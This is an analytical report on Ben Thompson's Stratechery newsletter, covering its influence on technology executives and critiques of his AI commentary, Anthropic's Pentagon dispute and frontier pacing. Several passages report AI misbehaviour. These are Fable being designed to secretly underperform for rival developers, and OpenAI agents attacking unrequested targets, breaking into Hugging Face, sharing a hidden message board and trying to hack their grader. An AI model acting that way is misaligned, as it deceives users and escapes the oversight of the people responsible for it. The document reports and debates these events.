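# Stratechery's influence on technology executives and the criticism of its AI commentary

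## What is Stratechery, and how far does it reach technology executives?

Stratechery is a subscription newsletter about the strategy and business of technology companies. Ben Thompson, an American analyst, started it in 2013 and has worked on it full-time since 2014. Since 2023 its main subject has been artificial intelligence, and his commentary on it has drawn both admirers and critics. Critics say that he dismisses the dangers of advanced AI, that he excused the US government's coercion of the AI company Anthropic, that his framing favours companies that already have a strong position in their market, and that his policy positions follow opinion in Silicon Valley.

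Thompson came to writing from inside the industry. In *About*, he lists an internship at Apple, jobs at Microsoft and at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, and an MBA from the Kellogg School of Management. He told Gilbert and Rosenthal (2022), in *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)*, an episode of their business podcast Acquired, that plenty of sites reviewed products and Wall Street covered financial results, but hardly anyone wrote about the strategy that connects the two. His favourite interview question at business school had been why a company made a decision that looked foolish from outside. Most people answered that the company was stupid, which he thought was almost never the reason.

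One article a week is free. Subscribers also get three Daily Updates a week, interviews, and podcasts. Thompson makes Sharp Tech with Andrew Sharp and Dithering with the Apple blogger John Gruber. He is not on Sharp China, which features the China writer Bill Bishop. By late 2022, half his subscribers were listening to the newsletter instead of reading it. Sharp Tech became a video podcast in October 2026, which the software developer Manton Reece (2026) welcomed on his blog.

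Thompson's business model was unusual when he began. Paid research on companies already existed, but it went to hedge funds and banks for $10,000 or more a year. Thompson charged $10 a month and hoped to attract many subscribers. He launched the paid version in April 2014, missed his targets for the first day, week and month, and reached 1,000 subscribers that November. When he announced the number, another 250 people signed up within 24 hours; he thinks they had been afraid of paying for something that would soon fold. The price had risen to $15 a month by July 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson on tech strategy, Intel's structural failure* (2025), a summary of his appearance on the technology talk show TBPN. On the show, he said the small fee helps keep him independent because no single subscriber pays enough to have power over him. It protects him less from pressure to agree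 with opinions that most of his readers share, and he acknowledged to Gilbert and Rosenthal that a subscription writer has to worry about pandering. Advertising returned in October 2026, when Thompson announced the payments company Stripe as exclusive sponsor in *Presented by Stripe* (2026).

### Aggregation Theory

Thompson's best-known idea is that internet companies gain power by owning the relationship with users instead of controlling supply. *Aggregation Theory* divides a consumer market into suppliers, distributors and users. A company earns outsize profits by monopolising one of these parts or by joining two of them.

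For example, a printed newspaper was once the main way to get written news to readers in its region. Because it controlled distribution, it could also control supply. It hired the writers, bundled their articles into one product and sold advertisers access to the people who bought it. The internet made delivery almost free, so owning a press and delivery vans was no longer much of an advantage. Google search broke up the bundle by taking readers straight to single articles, whichever paper had published them. Newspapers became interchangeable suppliers of pages that Google mostly did not pay for. Google had the users, and it sold advertising by combining its search results with what it knew about the person searching.

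The process then reinforces itself, because better search attracts more users, more users give publishers a reason to make their pages easy to find, and more pages improve the search. Thompson expected such markets to tend towards a single winner, since an aggregator can serve everyone on earth and improves as it gains users. He cited Uber and Airbnb as evidence that the pattern would reach industries with physical goods, since the internet can handle taxi dispatch and supply the trust that a hotel brand used to provide.

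The underlying principle, which Thompson took from the management scholar Clayton Christensen, is that profits leave the parts of a business chain that customers can swap freely and collect where one company has integrated two parts. He applied it to AI in *Agents Over Bubbles*, a March 2026 essay quoted in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026). He argued that a good AI agent, a system that carries out whole tasks on a user's behalf, depends on a close fit between the model and its "harness", the software that gives the model tools and steers it through the work. If that is right, profits should go to Anthropic and OpenAI, which build both, and companies that planned to treat models as interchangeable are in trouble.

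### Who reads it

The evidence is strongest that executives read Stratechery, weaker that they use its terms, and weakest that it changes their decisions.

Thompson says his subscribers come from over 85 countries and include executives in technology and in the industries it affects, venture capitalists and other investors. Fortune's 2021 profile, *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*, gives the same 85 countries, types of reader and admiring quotation from the *New York Times* as Thompson's page, and probably took them from there, so it offers little independent support. The profile does add an unofficial estimate, dated December 2020, of more than $3 million in revenue for that year. The Tilt's *Entrepreneur* profile gives a 2023 estimate of over $5 million a year and puts the newsletter's audience at 44,000. Both figures are outsiders' estimates, and they fit together only if nearly all of those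 readers pay, since 44,000 subscribers at the $120 a year Thompson was charging in December 2022 would pay about $5.3 million. When Gilbert suggested in 2022 that tens of thousands paid and millions read the free articles, Thompson objected only to the millions.

Stratechery's audience is modest in size, so the case for its influence rests on who reads it. John Collison, the co-founder of Stripe, introduced Thompson on his own podcast as the author of "the newsletter that everyone in tech reads". Thompson reprinted the exchange in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison on the Cheeky Pint*. Collison is a friend of Thompson's, and Stripe later became the sponsor. Gilbert and Rosenthal said that many of the leaders Thompson had interviewed by 2022 were regular readers, but did not say which. Those interviewees included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Farnam Street's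 podcast page *Ben Thompson* calls him "the hidden force shaping Silicon Valley's thinking" but gives no evidence.

In 2013, soon after Gruber recommended the new site to his own readers, Microsoft's head of strategy, Charlie Songhurst, contacted Thompson, who was then a junior employee at the company. By Thompson's account, Songhurst offered him a promotion and permission to live in Taiwan if he would join the strategy team, and Thompson declined. The story is Thompson's own, but it is a more telling case because it names an executive who read the work and tried to act on it.

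Investors describe Stratechery more warmly and in more detail. MBI Deep Dives' *An Ode to Ben Thompson* recounts how the author, newly hired at an investment firm in 2019, heard a colleague mention Aggregation Theory but doubt that it made sense. The author spent whole weekends reading the archive to catch up on the big technology companies. Peers at the time dismissed Stratechery as "just a blog". The author writes that almost everyone now reads it, so some investors see no advantage left in doing so.

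### Its terms and its interviews

Thompson's vocabulary has spread. Compound, a venture capital firm, reproduces his account of suppliers, distributors and users in an online guide to business models. Invest Like the Best's *Platforms, Ecosystems, and Aggregators* is a podcast episode about his theory and the steps for creating an aggregator. Outside the industry, Equitable Growth's *Must-read* notice recommended his essay on aggregation and antitrust to economists and policy people. These examples come from investors and commentators, though. Chief executives who use his terms are harder to find, and his interviews suggest that he often picks up terms from them.

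Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has given at least five of these interviews since 2019. OpenAI's Sam Altman gave one in February 2023, Thompson recalls in the introduction to a later pair of interviews, and in March 2026 alone Thompson published conversations with Huang and with Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm. Executives presumably keep coming back because they think the audience is worth addressing, which is better evidence of who reads Stratechery than praise from a podcast host. The format lets them explain a strategy at length while answering questions from someone who knows their last few earnings calls.

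In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, recorded in 2026 after his keynote at Microsoft's developer conference, Nadella disputed Thompson's prime example of why model and harness belong together. The example was E7, an expensive new bundle for business customers that Microsoft had built around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Thompson said Cowork looked hard to replace. Nadella replied that the version he was using already ran mostly on OpenAI's GPT models, and that Microsoft's harness would accept Anthropic's models, Microsoft's own, or any model whose weights a customer could download. Thompson conceded on the spot that he had been misinformed. He then added a note to the transcript that Microsoft's documentation still described Cowork as using Anthropic's models.

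That September, Thompson wrote that Nadella had broken the news that the arrangement was "only a temporary state of affairs" (Thompson's phrase), and that the product Microsoft shipped had taken a while to catch up with the claim. He also admitted to wavering on the importance of the harness, partly because he had since built one himself. Nadella had used the interview to correct a story that did not suit Microsoft, and Thompson's view shifted. Nadella also used his own terms, talking about "token capital" and about every firm needing a "hill-climbing machine", by which he meant a system that keeps improving AI models against the firm's private tests. Thompson had to stop him and ask for an explanation. Thousands of subscribers then received Nadella's terms along with Thompson's.

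### How two AI essays travelled

Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment* argued that the United States would not tolerate a private company claiming the final say over how the military uses its AI. Gruber (2026) quoted a long passage on his blog on March 2, the day the essay appeared. TBPN's hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, then interviewed Thompson about it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest investors in technology, soon republished the interview on its own podcast. Some of this is routine, because Gruber is Thompson's co-host and a16z regularly republishes TBPN interviews, including those with the firm's own founders. The outlets' audiences must also overlap a good deal, so the essay may have reached many of the same people several times.

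It is easier to show that Thompson's writing on Anthropic changed opinions. In June 2026, Reece, who runs the small publishing service Micro.blog, wrote that Thompson and Peter Steinberger, the creator of the AI agent OpenClaw, had shaped his thinking on the company most (Reece, 2026). He then quoted a new Stratechery article that accused Anthropic's leaders of wanting power over everyone. This is a direct statement of influence from someone who runs a software business, but he doesn't describe any action he took as a result.

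The other essay, "Capital in the 22nd Century", met a less friendly audience. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell published it over the winter holidays of 2025–26. It begins with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Patel and Trammell think this was wrong about the past because capital and labour needed each other. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. They argue that robots and AI that could do everything a worker does would end this effect. Nearly all wealth would then go to whoever was richest when the change came, or to their heirs, and a steep worldwide tax on capital would be close to the only way to prevent it.

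In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson was unconvinced by Patel and Trammell's argument. If machines can do every job, he wrote, they can meet everyone's material needs, and it matters much less who owns them. He also found it odd to imagine AI that powerful still obeying its owners and the property law of 2025, and thought AI that nobody controls was the more realistic fear. He noted that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, as people moved into better-paid work that nobody had foreseen. He expected people to keep wanting other people as artists, podcasters and lovers, so some work would keep its value because a person did it. He argued that Patel and Trammell assume envy will survive abundance, and that if it does, this preference for humans will too.

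The farming example is a weak reply to Patel and Trammell. People who left the land found work that machines could not yet do, but they are describing a world where no such work remains. The preference for humans is a better answer because a robot by definition cannot do work that people want a human to do, although it is still unclear how much of the world's income such work would earn.

Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* (2026) brought the dispute to a technology forum on January 6 and drew some fifty comments, most of them hostile. A commenter posting as Geoffrey.landis identified a weakness in Thompson's argument: even if machines can provide for everyone, their owners may choose not to, so the outcome depends on who owns them. Another pointed out that land, energy and raw materials would stay scarce however cheap labour became. Slashdot's summary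 also slightly overstated Thompson's agreement with Patel and Trammell. He had written that he "got" the logic of their argument, but the summary had him calling it sound. The episode is good evidence that his AI essays circulate well beyond paying subscribers, but a comment thread is very little evidence of whether they reach executives.

### Does it change what companies do?

We found no public statement in which an executive credits a Stratechery article with a particular decision, about AI or anything else. One may well exist, and executives seldom say what they read before making a decision. Some examples on record come close.

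The clearest example of Thompson's influence on a company is Substack, the newsletter platform. Thompson told Gilbert and Rosenthal that the pitch to its first investors was "Stratechery in a box", and Fortune reports that the founders have called him an inspiration. His example helped shape the company, but the founders were copying how he sells his analysis, not following its conclusions. At Automattic, he wrote a long document on what the company should do next, and its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, has told him that it had a big impact. Thompson is unsure how much it had, and in any case he wrote it as an employee.

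He counts Microsoft among his best calls. Early on he described what was wrong with the company and where it should go, and he says it has since adopted basically that strategy. The match doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft took his advice, since Nadella and his colleagues had every reason to work out the same strategy themselves.

In 2013 Thompson warned that Intel was doomed unless it started manufacturing chips for outside customers. Intel did not change course then, and according to TBPN Digest its shares rose for another eight or nine years because demand for server chips hid the problem. Stratechery was a few months old at the time of the warning and had a tiny readership, so the case is a poor test of the influence he might have now.

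## Does Thompson dismiss the dangers of advanced AI?

Thompson raised the fear of AI that nobody controls in his reply to Patel and Trammell, so he has not ignored the warnings. But he doubts that anyone can foresee the future well enough to justify strict control of the technology, and he has said he would accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid such control. The charge that he dismisses the dangers is fairer if it means that he gives them too little weight.

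The criticism that Thompson dismisses AI's dangers fits his podcast co-host better. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) wrote that "some people are just crazy" and that everyone needs to relax a bit about AI risk. Readers could easily mistake this for Stratechery's position because Sharp's site is part of its subscription bundle, but Thompson's own essays are more careful.

Few critics have answered Thompson by name on extinction risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, has argued at length for stronger precautions, but we found no reply from him to Thompson's 2026 essays. His objections below come from posts about other people or about AI in general. Unattributed objections are our own.

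### More AI as the defence against AI

Near the end of *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026), Thompson argues for open models, which anyone can download and run, and explains why he distrusts the judgement of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on AI security. If only closed systems existed, he writes, their owners would hold "unimaginable power". He suspects that Amodei wants that power for himself, and says that at a minimum he would prefer the US government to have it. He also thinks a few responsible companies cannot keep AI to themselves, because everyone else has a huge incentive to build it and many already have. He therefore concludes that "the best defense against AI will be AI", and that it is safer to have more AI and to make models open.

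Cybersecurity is the clearest example of how this could work. A model that finds holes in software is dangerous if only attackers have it, but if the people who maintain the software have an equally good one, they can find and repair the same holes.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Maintainers can often repair a program within days, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast, so a model that helps both sides equally may still favour the attacker. The owner of a closed model can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which used an unreleased model, Mythos, for security work. Thompson covered the project in *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. An open model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, and its developer cannot recall it.

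Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar point in *AI #197* after US security agencies and large technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption. He wrote that AI will keep gaining abilities nobody had considered in advance, and that some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead.

A more basic problem is that AI can defend people against AI only if the defending system does what its owners want. Amodei and Mowshowitz worry about systems that do not, and building more of those would make the danger worse. Thompson's argument is therefore much stronger as a response to people misusing AI than to AI escaping human control.

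His point about concentrated power holds up better. Even Mowshowitz treats it as a real dilemma. In *Pick Your Poison*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, he weighed the risks of a world with one dominant AI against those of a world with many. But people can share Thompson's fear of gatekeepers and still want a slowdown. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post by a developer who had dreamed of AI agents for almost nine years, calls on the government to slow AI down and also praises the companies that release open models. It describes a future in which two companies control access to AI as "dark".

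Thompson is probably right that others will build powerful AI whatever the leading companies do, but a delay could still help by giving researchers more time to make the systems safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to slow China down.

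Thompson allows that there is "room for disagreement" on all of this, and he takes some dangers of AI very seriously. He writes of his "tremendous discomfort" with AI surveillance, because people's privacy used to depend largely on how much effort it took to spy on them. His impatience is mostly with people who debate how AI ought to behave without asking who has the power to enforce it. He told the hosts of TBPN, in TBPN Digest's paraphrase, that Anthropic and the wider alignment community had been having dorm-room arguments.

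### How capable he thinks the models are

Thompson takes AI's capabilities seriously. In June 2026 he wrote that Fable, Anthropic's new public model, made its competitors feel "small and dumb". He also expected that if the current model was not powerful enough to justify drastic government action, the next one or the one after that would be, particularly now that models help create their successors.

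Thompson is stricter about the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that OpenAI's Astra model had reached it. Two days later Thompson disagreed, because he defines AGI as AI that learns continuously. He had been planning a home server and kept getting bad advice from Claude, whose knowledge stopped in January. Reece (2026) accepted the definition but replied that models' memory had become "almost indistinguishable from learning". Reece's own coding agent had built up seven megabytes of short notes about his work.

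The dispute over Thompson's definition has little bearing on safety. A system that learns nothing after training can still break into a computer network, and a company can replace it with a more capable one a few months later. Thompson did not use the definition to argue that current models are safe.

### Safety as a business advantage

Anthropic said in April that Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for a public release. Two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, and cynics decided that the warning had been marketing. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson sympathised with the cynics but did not join them. He could believe that the model was unusually dangerous and that Anthropic had been right to release it cautiously. He explains the company's behaviour by its leaders' sincere belief that only they take the danger seriously enough, which lets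 them make choices that suit the business and see those choices as safety measures.

Thompson starts from a commercial problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars building advanced models, while other developers, mostly Chinese, have used those models' outputs to train cheap or free ones. To earn lasting profits, Thompson argues, the labs need to deal directly with users and replace the software companies between them. They also need records of real work to improve their models. He thinks this is a major reason they sell subscriptions so cheaply. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 Claude plan buys $8,000 worth of use.

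His first example is data retention. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses it had promised to store no data for. The company said it needed the records to catch people bypassing the model's guardrails and would not train on them. Thompson replied that Anthropic had done nothing to bind itself, such as storing the data with a third party, and he suspected it would start using the data if customers did not leave. He offered no evidence that Anthropic had trained on the data.

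The other example is more damaging to Anthropic. At launch, the company said that Fable would secretly perform worse when people used it to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic would do this by altering their prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings, and users would not see a refusal or a switch to a weaker model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that Fable might otherwise speed up developers whose safety precautions were weaker than Anthropic's.

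Critics objected quickly. In a post that Reece shared, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, and had "said they'll sabotage others who try". Reece also quoted Thompson's June 10 update, which described "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision" that Anthropic's supporters saw as a regrettable safety measure. Anthropic then withdrew the hidden limits. Fable now passes such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

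Thompson had a good case against the secrecy. A company that will quietly weaken its product for some customers gives all of them a reason to distrust it. But he went much further, concluding that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models and that its leaders in effect want "power over everything and everyone". The policy does not show that. Anthropic wrote that it was worried about developers without comparable safeguards and was unsure how serious the risk was. It also gave up the secrecy when people complained, which a company seeking total control would be unlikely to do.

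The essay is also in tension with Thompson's January 2025 argument that a culture of safety had slowed OpenAI down. By June 2026 he was attributing OpenAI's loss of its lead to a long internal conflict between the research lab it had been and the consumer company it had accidentally become. Many of its best people left for Anthropic, where the mission, staff and business were aligned. On this account, the company that cared more about safety pulled ahead, partly because researchers wanted to work there. Thompson's later account makes it hard to believe that a strong safety culture is a handicap overall, though safety rules can still delay a product.

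He compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. He says he respects this unity of belief and business, but fears it in a company that may build superintelligence. He is plainly worried about powerful AI, but mainly about the people who will own it. Neither this essay nor *Anthropic and Alignment* considers how likely it is that the owners will lose control. Even if Thompson has described Anthropic's motives perfectly, that tells us little about the danger, because a company can profit from fear of a danger that is real.

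### "Roll the dice"

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which the most capable models improve, which he called pacing the frontier. *阿莫迪的响指* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay, highlights two of his reasons. The first is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, so progress may outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that a group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He wanted time for work that more money cannot speed up, such as testing models and learning how they work inside.

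Thompson answered two days later. Stratechery's one-line summary of his update calls the plan unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". Reece quoted the ending, where Thompson says he finds the idea of a national or global regulator of intelligence so off-putting that he would "roll the dice and bet on humans figuring it out". Thompson added that survival isn't everything and that living freely also matters a lot. Reece, who usually agrees with him, was "not sure" about all the implications.

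Here Thompson accepts the risk for the sake of liberty. A government office that decides who may build or run powerful AI would be very valuable to an authoritarian, and citizens might find it hard to abolish. A week later he illustrated his position with New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die". Someone who lives by that motto risks their own life, but Thompson would also be risking the lives of people who would happily accept a regulator and of children who have no say. He could reply that a global regulator would also bind people without their consent, which is true, but they could still campaign to change it.

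He had also been friendlier to regulation in March, when he called for new laws and stronger accountable oversight to deal with AI surveillance. The two positions are consistent if he wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI but not its development. But rules about use would come too late for a system that does harm while its developer is still training or testing it.

Amodei's proposals may also have been less drastic than Thompson feared. One was to give independent evaluators the same access to a lab as its employees. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, thought the plan was too weak. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks, and Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors can impose serious penalties.

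### Foresight and future people

Thompson expanded on his reasons in *Frontier Overhangs* on September 21. He blames much of the anxiety about AI on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, and on its wing that prioritises preventing human extinction. He argues that if possible future people count as much as people alive now, their number makes almost any restriction look worthwhile. He rejects that premise, doubts our ability to foresee the future, and has "faith in humanity figuring things out along the way". He also compares the movement to a religion that treats questions as heresy, and calls himself a heretic.

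This is a reasonable criticism of one school of philosophy, and many philosophers share his unease about giving possible people so much weight. But one can worry about extinction without that premise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will cause it within a decade at more than 10%. Even if the true chance is only 1%, that is an expected 80 million deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Thompson would have to argue that the risk is far smaller still, or that freedom is worth that many expected deaths.

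Support for a slowdown also extends well beyond effective altruism. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argues that a slowdown would eventually lead to faster progress, on the principle that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

Some evidence supports Thompson's doubt about foresight. Sharp points out that in 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, was among the researchers who thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although it now looks harmless. People who have raised false alarms deserve some scepticism when they raise another. But Amodei's record is more mixed than Sharp suggests. According to Phoenix, he thought the 2023 calls for a pause made no sense because the models of that time could not even work as agents.

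Uncertainty about what the next models will do can also be a reason for caution, because nobody can promise that people will work out how to handle them in time. Governments can usually loosen a rule that turns out to be too strict, but nobody could correct a mistake that kills everyone. Thompson's best answer is that control over intelligence might also be permanent, since whoever held it could use AI to keep it. He would need to show that the modest measures now proposed would lead to such control.

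### Would a slowdown help the labs?

Thompson believes that concern about safety motivates the call for pacing, but he argues that a slowdown would also solve several business problems for the frontier labs. He calls these problems "overhangs" and says they formed because models were improving so fast.

He begins with the capability overhang, which usually means that models can already do much more than their users have learned to do with them. Thompson had seen some of the possibilities himself when he took up programming with AI agents. Within a few months, he had started several projects and finished a few. If most customers are further behind than he is, a lab could grow for some time by helping them use the models it already has. If frontier models advanced more slowly, the lab would have time to build products for these customers before the next model made those products out of date.

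Other commentators also saw a commercial side. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race to spend billions on ever bigger models may not be the best sales pitch. Phoenix noted that Anthropic's growth had begun to flatten before Amodei's essay appeared. The company's annualised revenue rose by about $17 billion between April and May 2026, but by only $5 billion between June and July.

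Yet slowing down could also hurt the labs, for a reason Thompson gave in June. If rivals quickly copy each new model and give the result away, a leading lab stays ahead only by releasing a better one, and a pause would give those rivals time to catch up. The labs would clearly benefit only if the slowdown also applied to their competitors, so whether it serves their interests depends on how governments design it.

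People who agree that AI companies are self-interested draw opposite conclusions from it. Karpf noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks the industry cannot restrain itself, so he wants someone else to restrain it. Phoenix's commentator asked whether the leading companies had seen a real danger ahead or wanted to make their lead permanent, and guessed that both were true.

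### The evidence from 2026

The people closest to the technology are often the most alarmed. Hubinger's estimate was personal, and he judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Amodei has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10 to 25%. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

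Sharp replies that these people are ideologues from a San Francisco echo chamber and that nobody should defer to them by default. He has a point, because their estimates are judgements rather than measurements. People who fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety. But the estimates come from more than one company and more than one role, and it would be strange to ignore them when deciding whether to take the risk.

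Reports of what models have done are harder to dismiss. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI discovered only then that models in training had for months had access to what amounted to a shared message board. Phoenix adds that the agents tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was negligible. Sharp considers the reporting overdramatic and says the behaviour was not emergent, meaning that the models had not come up with it on their own.

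Thompson could fairly say that people did figure this one out. But they took months to notice the message board, and they were lucky that the mistake did little harm. His bet depends on people noticing such problems before the models can do serious damage, and by his own account the models are improving very fast.

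## Did Thompson excuse government coercion of Anthropic?

Thompson's suspicion of Anthropic's leaders also affected how he wrote about the company's fight with the US government. He did not want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he thought its main measure against the company was excessive. But he partly excused the officials responsible, because he wrote as if Anthropic should have seen the punishment coming and said little about whether the officials should have behaved differently.

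### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that it was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He did not object in principle to autonomous weapons, but he thought current models were too unreliable for them and offered to help with the research.

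In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence contract work. Amodei said no American company had ever received that label. Hegseth also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Late on February 27, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for classified work.

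Hegseth made his two designations of Anthropic under separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation and the wider bans on August 27. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier but that the broad measures were "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings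 in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The argument from force

Thompson published *Anthropic and Alignment* on March 2, while the United States was bombing Iran. He starts by calling international law fake because nobody has the power to enforce it. He argues that what a country can get away with depends on its strength, and that nuclear weapons add greatly to it, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea.

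He then turns to Amodei's January remark that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", and asks what would follow if this were literally true. If a private company had invented nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he writes, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. Thompson says today's models are "obviously not yet so powerful", but that nobody has argued harder than Amodei that they will be. He therefore sees two possibilities: Anthropic accepts a "subservient position" and leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the President, or the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

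Thompson distinguishes his argument from a democratic one made by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Thompson agrees with Luckey's argument and calls it very good, but describes his own as "much more basic and brutal".

Thompson is gentler in much of the essay. He calls the designation an extreme measure and points out that Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went beyond the law. He wants the company to survive as an American AI champion. He also shares its worry about surveillance, calls for new laws on it, and wishes that telephone companies had taken a similar stand a decade ago, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting.

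The comparison with international law is the weakest step in Thompson's argument. No court can make countries obey, but courts can make American companies and officials obey. On TBPN, Thompson extended his point to taxes, saying he pays them because otherwise someone with guns would come to his house and take him to jail. That is true, but those people need legal authority to do it, and a judge can tell them to stop, as Lin told the government. Anthropic is still fighting the label that survived, which it says has cost it billions of dollars. It has not submitted, and nobody has destroyed it or removed Amodei.

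Thompson also writes about "the U.S." as if it had a single will. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic by September. Thompson could fairly answer that the models were not yet powerful enough to test his prediction, and that a government facing something like a nuclear weapon would be more united and less patient with judges.

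### Fascism or democracy?

Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, described the essay as "Ben Thompson making a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber quoted that remark but read the same passage as "the case against corporatocracy". He asked whether elected leaders or the chief executives of defence contractors should set defence policy. He also complained that Congress was missing from the affair.

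Patel's alarm is understandable, because the passage he and Gruber both quoted contains the phrase "might makes right" and the choice between submission and destruction. But fascism is a poor description of Thompson's essay, in which he asks for stronger oversight of the government and leaves the decisions to an elected Congress and President. Gruber's reading fits the rest of the essay better, although he assumes that Anthropic was trying to set defence policy.

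Matt Birchler wrote the most detailed criticism in *What are you going to do, stop me?*, a post on his blog Birchtree. On the Friday of the deadline, he nearly posted a joke predicting that Thompson would side with the government, but decided it would be mean to criticise someone for an article that didn't exist yet. Thompson's article appeared on Monday. Birchler objects to its argument from force, which he calls the language of authoritarians and schoolyard bullies. He also notes how much Thompson asks Anthropic to concede because of a prediction about future models, when Thompson often criticises opponents of monopoly for wanting to regulate based on predictions.

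Birchler goes too far when he describes Thompson as saying it is "actually good" that the Pentagon can dictate terms to a company, because the essay does not contain that claim. Birchler's point about Congress is much better. He writes that Congress has passed no law on the military use of AI, so "any lawful use" permits almost anything, and that the executive alone demanded those terms. If elected lawmakers ought to decide and have not done so, it is hard to see why the defence secretary's preference should count as the democratic one.

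Thompson argued on TBPN that someone has to decide which uses are allowed, and that if the test is not legality, a private executive is deciding. He has had the same argument about antitrust for years, in which he says that the old laws do not fit companies like Google and that Congress should write new ones, and people always tell him this is impossible. He sympathises, but thinks that letting Amodei decide because Congress won't amounts to "giving up on the democratic process". This is a good reason to lobby for a surveillance law, but it doesn't show that a company must help with the surveillance until the law passes.

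### Was he predicting or approving?

On TBPN, Thompson said that "this was not a normative article" and that he wished he had included that caveat. By "intolerable", he had meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. He thought the government was trying to hurt Anthropic, not just replace it, and he did not endorse that. He also regretted "putting this all on Anthropic", which had left him open to the criticism that he was defending the White House. A reader's notes on his March 3 subscriber update, *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), record the same defence.

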